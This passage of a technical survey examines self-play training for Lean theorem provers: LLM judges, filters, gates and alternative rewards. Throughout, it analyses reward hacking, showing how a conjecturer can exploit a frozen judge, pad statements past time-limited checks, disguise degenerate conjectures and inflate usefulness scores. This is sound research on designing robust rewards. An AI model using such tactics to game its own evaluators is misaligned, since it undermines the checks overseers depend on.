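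Repeating the filter every round could compensate for this, but only with a reliable ranking, which *E* does not provide for statements like `case_split`. If the filter always removed degenerate conjectures first and the conjecturer then reproduced the survivors in the same proportions, the share of sound conjectures would grow by a factor of 1.25 each round. A batch that started 80% degenerate would then have no degenerate conjectures left within eight rounds.

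Dong and Ma tested training without certain components, but did not test removing the filter, so its effect is unknown. The filter applies only to the conjecturer's training data, so the prover can still train on proofs of the conjectures it drops. Bailey and colleagues ran both methods on their own problems, and theirs overtook Dong and Ma's after about a million generations, but the two methods differ in much more than how they detect padding.

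### The Guide's ratings

It is hard to write a rule about symbols that determines whether two alternatives belong together. Bailey and colleagues leave this judgment to the Guide, which receives the target theorem and the conjecture in Lean, but not any proofs or the pass rate. They tell it in the prompt that the conjecture should help with the target, either as a lemma in its proof or as practice in similar techniques, and ask it for three ratings.

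| Rating | Scale | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0 to 5 | Unrelated and trivial, or a copy of the target | Makes the target dramatically easier |
| Redundancy | 0 or 1 | Proof needs every premise | Some premises are unnecessary |
| Complexity of the conclusion | 0 to 4 | One clear claim | Many largely unrelated alternatives, or deep nesting |

If the complexity rating is 3 or 4, the Guide's score is 0. Otherwise:

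score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

The highest possible score is 8. A complexity of 2 allows closely related alternatives, and a complexity of 3 covers two or three unrelated ones. For a conjecture with the top relevance rating and no redundant premises, raising the complexity from 2 to 3 lowers the score from 6 to 0. The Guide could reasonably give `case_split` a 2 or a 3, since its clauses all concern remainders but are otherwise unconnected.

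The formula penalizes other faults much less. A redundant premise lowers the score by one point out of eight. A copy of the target has a relevance of 0 but still scores 3 if its conclusion is simple and it has no redundant premises. So does a trivial lemma unrelated to the target. The difficulty part of the reward has to exclude such conjectures.

The conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by the difficulty reward, so it is zero if either is zero. Otherwise, difficulty can make up for poor quality. For example, an unrelated conjecture with a score of 3 and one accepted proof in eight attempts receives 3 × 7/8 = 2.625 before rescaling. A useful conjecture with a score of 7 and five accepted proofs in eight receives the same reward, 7 × 3/8 = 2.625, provided it is not among the easiest 30% of the batch.

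### Fine-tuning and freezing the Guide

Before fine-tuning, only 54.7% of the Guide's answers had the required format. The conjecturer had a similar problem at first but improved during training. The Guide stays frozen during training, so Bailey and colleagues fine-tuned it beforehand on 2,048 well-formatted answers written by GPT-4.1 mini, which raised the share of usable answers above 99%. These examples may also have made the Guide rate conjectures more like GPT-4.1 mini does. Bailey and colleagues do not compare the Guide's ratings with those of mathematicians.

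They report that the wording of the prompt strongly affects what the conjecturer writes, but the rubric covers only the flaws they had noticed in their test run. For example, the conjecture `hidden` has contradictory hypotheses, but its conclusion is short and its proof needs its only premise, so it can score full marks for simplicity and lack of redundancy. The rubric directly penalizes disjunctions and complex conclusions, so their rarity in the run with the Guide shows that the Guide enforced its rubric, but is weaker evidence that the conjectures were good in other ways.

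The Guide is frozen, so the conjecturer has a fixed judge to exploit. During training, the Guide's average score started high and stayed high. This could mean that the conjectures remained good, or that the conjecturer had learned to write clean statements that only seem relevant. Even a conjecture's name could influence the Guide, since the prompt includes the conjecture's text and Bailey and colleagues do not mention hiding names. They report no such exploit, and the prover's continued progress on the targets suggests that any gaming was not severe.

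They also looked at the last 300 targets the prover solved. As the prover came closer to solving a target, it trained on more of the conjectures written for that target. Useful conjectures would produce this pattern, but so would a prover that was getting better at everything.

Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the kinds of conjecture that help will change as the prover improves. They suggest training the Guide to score conjectures highly when they soon led to a solution of their target.

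### How well models judge mathematical interest

A language model can distinguish a statement that expresses one idea, such as "*p* divides *a* or *p* divides *b*", from a list of unrelated remainders, even without an explicit rule. Its judgments are useful only if they agree reasonably well with mathematicians'.

Gangloff gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from 2024, only the statements of Mathlib theorems, without their names, and asked it to rate each from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. In pairs of theorems from the same subfield, it gave the higher rating to the one mathematicians had singled out 76% to 81% of the time, depending on whether they had marked it as a main result, named it or put it on a list of notable results. A weighted sum of 15 measurable features, including the length of the statement and the depth of the proof, reached 78% to 83%. The model's ratings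 and these features each contain some information that the other lacks, since combining them reached 81% to 87%.

Self-play often requires a finer choice between several versions of one theorem. For 1,467 singled-out theorems, Gangloff had a language model write special cases, generalizations, weaker versions and trivial variants, and kept those that a prover could prove. With the trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the original first in 45% of the groups, compared with 26% for a random choice. The 45% figure is more relevant to self-play because a conjecturer prompted with a theorem writes much the same kinds of variant. More recent models may do better, but the Guide has only 7 billion parameters, fewer than a quarter as many as this judge.

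Training a scoring rule on known kinds of bad statement does not solve the problem. Gangloff fitted one to distinguish originals from variants, leaving out features that revealed the surrounding text or how a model had built the variant. When tested on a kind of variant missing from its training examples, the rule ranked the original higher in 55% of pairs for weaker versions, 56% for generalizations and only 16% for special cases, where chance would give 50%. The rule had learned how the language model constructed each kind of variant. A Guide trained on known kinds of padding could fail in the same way when the conjecturer produces a new kind.

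Models' ratings of interest may also mostly reflect difficulty. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from 12 models with those of 63 people on 18 problems based on school competitions. The *R*² between interest and difficulty ratings, meaning the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for, averaged 0.47 within each person's ratings and was at least 0.9 for reasoning models. A reasoning model used as a judge would therefore mostly duplicate what the pass rate already measures, and might reward a conjecture because its padding makes it look hard.

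In Mathlib too, a theorem's difficulty is a poor measure of how interesting it is. Gangloff had DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the model that Bailey and colleagues started from, attempt 8,539 theorems 32 times each. It proved 8% of the singled-out theorems and 38% of random ones at least once, so the theorems that mathematicians value tend to be harder. But ranking theorems by difficulty alone put a singled-out theorem above another theorem in only 53% to 56% of pairs.

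The models in Mishra and colleagues' study agreed fairly well with people on average ratings of interest, with *R*² between 0.48 and 0.78, compared with 0.72 between two halves of the human group. These figures come from very few problems, and including one as obviously dull as "What is 28 + 13?" makes agreement easier. None of the problems was in Lean.

Differences in taste seem to be a smaller obstacle. Gangloff found that one shared set of weights kept 91% to 99% of the predictive power of weights fitted separately to main results, listed theorems and named theorems. Individual authors had stable preferences about which of their results to state in an introduction, but these were small compared with what they shared. Mishra and colleagues found that a single model usually fails to reproduce the spread of human opinion, while a small pool of different models comes close. A pool might also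 be harder for a conjecturer to exploit, but they did not test this, since none of the problem-writing models in their study trained on the ratings.

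## Filtering the conjectures or changing the reward

Designers can use the tests for contradictions, triviality, duplicates and padding to keep conjectures that fail out of the training data, or to lower the conjecturer's reward for them. They can also replace the pass rate with another objective, such as how much a theorem helps with later proofs.

The effect of a gate depends on whose training data it controls. If it controls only the prover's data, the conjecturer still earns its usual reward for rejected conjectures, so training doesn't discourage them. The gate may even prolong the problem. A disguise normally stops earning reward once the prover learns to recognize it, but the gate keeps the rejected conjectures out of the prover's training, so their pass rates may stay in the rewarded range.

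If the gate also controls the conjecturer's data, it is equivalent to multiplying the reward by 0 for a rejected conjecture and by 1 for any other. A graded term, such as the Guide's score, usually reduces the reward without removing it.

Even a strict gate can leave an incentive to write degenerate conjectures if they are much easier to produce than sound ones. Suppose that a padded conjecture always has a suitable pass rate, but only one in twenty attempts at a sound conjecture does. If the gate rejects 90% of padded conjectures and 10% of sound ones, a padded conjecture earns reward 10% of the time, more than twice the 4.5% for an attempt at a sound one.

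### The arithmetic of a gate

Let *p* now be the degenerate share of the conjectures that reach a gate. Let *r* be the detection rate, the share of degenerate conjectures that the gate rejects, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of sound conjectures that it rejects. Then:

degenerate share among survivors = *p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

The table shows the result for *f* = 0.1.

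| Degenerate share before the gate | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% | 50% |
| 80% | 31% | 69% | 80% |

With *r* = 0.9, the gate divides the ratio of degenerate to sound conjectures by nine. A ratio of 1 to 9 becomes 1 to 81, but a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes only 4 to 9. The same gate therefore leaves a much smaller share of degenerate conjectures in a healthy run than in one that has already collapsed, where it also discards 74% of the batch.

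If a second gate had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, the ratio of degenerate to non-degenerate conjectures would fall from 4:9 to 4:81, or just under 5% degenerate. But many of the tests have related weaknesses. Hypothesis rejection and the search for trivial proofs both rely on a limited search, so enough clutter in a conjecture can defeat both.

### How training lowers the detection rate

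The detection rate *r*, the share of degenerate conjectures that the gate rejects, can fall during training even if the gate doesn't change, because it is an average over different kinds of conjecture and training changes the mix. Suppose that 90% of the degenerate conjectures are plain and 10% are disguised, and that the gate rejects 98% of the plain ones and 18% of the disguised ones. Then *r* = 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90, and 82% of the degenerate conjectures that survive are disguised. If the conjecturer learns to reproduce the survivors in the same proportions, *r* falls to about 0.32 in the next round and 0.18 in the one after.

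In this example, the degenerate share of all conjectures still shrinks slowly, because the gate rejects 18% of the disguised conjectures but only 10% of the sound ones. If it rejected 5% of the disguised ones, their share would grow every round.

A conjecturer can easily learn to disguise trivial statements when the test has a fixed time limit, because a statement passes if its proof takes just longer than the limit. For example, `aesop` can prove that the sum of four even numbers is even. If longer sums take longer to prove, a conjecturer can add terms until the search runs out of time. The difficulty reward also favours adding terms. If the limit is raised, the conjecturer only needs to add more terms, and the test takes longer on every sound conjecture that the search cannot prove, because the search runs for the full limit.

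The claim that *r* declines rests on argument rather than measurement. Neither Dong and Ma nor Bailey and colleagues report how the accuracy of the elegancy filter or the Guide changed during training. Researchers could measure the decline by having people label a sample of conjectures from each stage, or by running a separate test that has no influence on training, so that evading it would not directly increase the conjecturer's reward.

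### An experiment with gates in programming

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared gates and rewards in self-play on Python programs. A proposer writes a function and an input, and a solver predicts the output. One model with 4 billion parameters plays both roles. The gate admits a program only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice.

The solver's reward depends either on the program's actual output or on agreement, the share of the solver's 16 answers that match. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the actual output or the output the proposer claimed. The experiment also used a small language with 15 operators, in which every valid program outputs exactly one integer. The last two columns of the table give test accuracy, which before training was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

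| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Actual output | Actual output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Actual output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Actual output | Actual output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Actual output | Claimed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Actual output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
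| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In the Python experiments, every run with the gate improved and every run without it collapsed. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was correct. When the reward used the actual output, the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output depended on things like random hashing, so there was no stable answer to learn. Pu and colleagues conclude that self-play needs a strict gate more than a better reward.

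They also tested partial gates, with agreement as the solver's reward. When the gate admitted 5% of the invalid programs, the gap between agreement and true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was 0.651 when the gate admitted 20%, and 0.004 when it admitted 40%. The average over a mixed set of tests hid this collapse, because it was still slightly above its starting value. In the notation above, the gate at 40% had *r* = 0.6 and *f* = 0, so it was far better than chance.

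Another run used the strict gate for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of invalid programs. Its accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict gate throughout. Admitting 5% from the first step had done almost no harm, and starting later should do less, so the results may vary considerably from run to run.

Of the experiment's setups, the small language with a reward based on the actual output is the most similar to Lean. Lean's proof checker gives the same verdict every time, apart from timeouts, and the prover gains nothing when its attempts merely agree. In the two runs with this reward and no gate, accuracy stayed near its starting value. Runs with the gate ended slightly higher, but with 150 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 4 points. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect a Lean prover's accuracy to fall to near zero without a gate,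 and no such fall occurred in Bailey and colleagues' run without the Guide.

The gate tests for unstable output rather than triviality, so a program that ignores its input and prints 0 passes. Judging whether a statement is worth proving is much harder than running a program twice.

The comparison with rewards is narrower than the conclusion suggests, because the rewards differ only in where the correct answer comes from, and none penalizes poor tasks as the Guide does. The proposer even earns the highest reward for tasks that the solver always gets wrong. Pu and colleagues note that a gate and a Guide could work together.

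The warning about delayed damage is more likely to carry over. A self-play loop can produce bad training data for some time before test results fall, so designers should inspect the conjectures directly.

### Rewarding diversity

Chen and Li study a different objective, based on their graph of theorems. Their growth result depends on five assumptions:

- Training starts from theorems with known proofs.
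- A prover trained on a distribution of theorems with known proofs reaches a success rate of at least *p* on all but a fraction ε of them. Here *p* is a fixed threshold.
- The success rates of neighbouring theorems differ by at most *p*/2 for every prover under study.
- The conjecturer can list the neighbours of any theorem.
- The graph is infinite and well connected. If each theorem in a finite set counts its own links, at least a fraction 1/κ of the total lead out of the set.

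This version of the last assumption applies to a conjecturer that chooses uniformly among a theorem's neighbours. If the prover has learned a theorem, its success rate on each neighbour is at least *p*/2, so a modest number of attempts should find a proof. Training on these proofs raises the success rate to *p* again, and the next round reaches the neighbours' neighbours. Chen and Li prove that after *t* rounds the number of theorems with a success rate of at least *p* is, with high probability, at least a constant times:

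((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ

With κ = 2 and ε = 0.05, this bound grows by about 18% per round.

Padding can satisfy the connectivity assumption. If a conjecturer starts with one theorem and repeatedly adds one of three routine clauses, the results form a tree in which each theorem is linked to one shorter version and three longer ones. At least half of the links from any finite set lead out of it, so κ = 2. If the other assumptions also hold, the bound guarantees that the number of proved theorems grows exponentially, even though they all contain the same idea.

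Chen and Li therefore propose a measure of diversity. Draw a theorem from the conjecturer's distribution μ and take τ random steps through the graph. If *q*(*x*) is the probability of ending at theorem *x*, and π(*x*) is the share of time that a long random walk spends there, then:

Div(μ) = 1 / Σₓ (*q*(*x*)² / π(*x*))

Suppose the graph has *N* theorems, each with the same number of neighbours, and the walk is equally likely to end at any of *m* theorems. Then Div(μ) = *m*/*N*, the share of the graph that the walk reaches. Chen and Li prove that a high Div(μ) guarantees that many theorems lie within τ steps of a theorem the prover can prove.

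Their improved conjecturer chooses among a theorem's neighbours to maximize this measure. Suppose the graph consists of clusters of 1,000 theorems, and each theorem is linked to every other theorem in its cluster and to one theorem in each of four other clusters. An ordinary random walk leaves its cluster in about 0.4% of steps, or 4 in 1,003. The improved conjecturer leaves in about 80% of steps, because neighbours inside the cluster mostly lead to the same places. If a thousand rewordings of one theorem form such a cluster, the conjecturer should leave it quickly.

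Some degenerate conjectures would still score well. One example is two easy theorems from unrelated subjects joined with "and". If every prover under study nearly always proves both, the combined theorem has almost the same success rate as each part, so the graph can link it to both. It then connects two clusters, which is what the improved conjecturer searches for. Chen and Li's procedure discards theorems that are too hard for the prover, but not those that are too easy. The padded tree is not ruled out either, because every finite set of theorems counts as diverse in a graph that well connected.

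The framework is theoretical, and Chen and Li report no training run. Finding the neighbours of a Lean theorem exactly would require knowing how often every prover in the class succeeds in proving it. Chen and Li suggest learning embeddings to estimate how much the walks from two theorems overlap, but this still requires a way to list neighbours. They also note that the framework does not represent combining two theorems, such as deriving *X* → *Z* from *X* → *Y* and *Y* → *Z*.

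### Rewarding compression and usefulness

Another idea is to reward theorems that make mathematics shorter. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, propose two measures. One is the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement, much like Dong and Ma's elegancy score. They give a family of theorems that exploits it. Each theorem states that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than *k* symbols. A short expression can define an enormous *k*, but any proof must be at least roughly √*k* symbols long. The ratio therefore has no upper limit, even though the theorems differ only in *k*. A prover in self-play could not write out the proofs for enormous *k*, but a moderate *k* would still give a high ratio.

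The other measure expands every definition in a theorem and its proof down to primitive symbols, then divides the expanded length by the original length. The longest expansion in Mathlib has about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. This measure would reward a trivial statement about a complicated object, such as that the object equals itself, because the statement and proof are short but their expansion is very long. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that the measure could bias a system towards abstraction for its own sake.

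A theorem's usefulness in other proofs is harder to fake. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) judges a set of theorems by how well it shortens new proofs and by how much space it takes to write down. A simple version for one theorem is:

gain = total reduction in the length of other proofs − length of the theorem

A renamed copy has a negative gain, because the original already provides the same savings. Padding adds length without saving anything. Bundling theorems does not help, since a conjunction takes about as much space as the theorems written separately. A vacuous theorem has almost no use, because anyone who cites it must first prove its contradictory hypotheses, which is possible only in a case that is already contradictory.

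Trivial lemmas can still score well. A lemma that saves one step in each of 10,000 proofs has a larger gain than a deep theorem that saves 500 steps in each of 10 proofs. Such a lemma may belong in a library, but the prover learns little from it.

A conjecturer could also make a pointless lemma look useful by writing conjectures that need it. For example, it could write a lemma with a 200-line proof, then 100 conjectures that each include the lemma's conclusion as an extra clause. Citing the lemma saves nearly 20,000 lines. Aksenov and colleagues suggest a refinement modelled on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in which a theorem gains value by supporting other valuable theorems. A conjecturer could exploit that too, by producing a large group of worthless theorems that cite one another. Counting only proofs of human-supplied problems closes this loophole, and Lin and colleagues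 chose theorems for their library this way.

Usefulness is also a weak guide to what mathematicians value. Gangloff found that later use in Mathlib, by itself, ranked a singled-out theorem above another in only 58% to 63% of pairs. Adding later use to features available when the theorem was proved did not improve the ranking. For definitions, later use was the better guide. A reward for usefulness also can't be calculated until the later proofs exist.

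How a program measures compression affects which lemmas it rewards. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) estimates that Mathlib achieves 73% of the compression available in its proofs, but its measure counts only repeated passages. It misses general lemmas that are applied to different cases, and most lemmas in mathematics are of this kind. A reward based on this measure would favour extracting identical passages over finding the general fact behind them.

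*Generative Logic* (2025) shows how much a compression step can remove. In a run on basic arithmetic, its conjecturer produced 1,001 candidates, and one supplied lemma was added. A filter kept 172 of these, the prover proved 129, and compression reduced them to 36 essential theorems. The program is deterministic, so the result doesn't show how well compression would work against a conjecturer trained to pass it.

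A system can also learn what to reward. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) uses a language model to write short programs that measure interestingness. These programs led to better discovery of concepts in number theory and finite fields than hand-written measures did. People can read such a program and look for loopholes before using it. But the search for a measure needs its own criterion of success, and a flaw in that criterion can carry over into the measure.

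### Rewarding progress on a target

Putting an unsolved target in the conjecturer's prompt, as Bailey and colleagues do, changes the topic of its conjectures but not how the difficulty reward scores them. Changing the incentive requires making the reward depend on the target.

*Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) gives three conditions for a useful lemma: it helps prove the target, it is provable, and it is easier to prove than the target. A program can test the first condition by assuming the lemma and trying to prove the target from it. The third condition excludes the target itself, which could otherwise qualify.

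A reward based on these conditions could require an accepted proof of the lemma, an accepted proof of the target that uses it, and a failed attempt to prove the target without it. A false lemma would fail the first requirement, and a trivial one would usually fail the last, because the prover could prove the target without it. A vacuous lemma could help only if the target's own hypotheses were contradictory or the proof reached an impossible case. A useful lemma with routine clauses attached would still earn the reward, so the program would have to delete the clauses that the target's proof does not use.

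A restatement of the target could also earn the reward by luck. Suppose the prover succeeds on 5% of attempts at both the target and a reworded copy, and makes eight attempts at each. It has a 0.34 probability of proving the copy at least once and a 0.66 probability of failing all eight attempts at the target. In about 22% of cases it proves the copy but not the target, so the copy appears to have been the missing lemma. More attempts at the target would reduce this error, as would a separate test for restatements.

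The main drawback is that the reward would be rare. Bailey and colleagues had 3,323 targets, and each could yield a reward only once, when the prover first solved it. Their conjecturer wrote more than 200,000 statements over 200 rounds, so fewer than 2% of them could have earned a reward, even if every target had been solved with the help of a conjecture.
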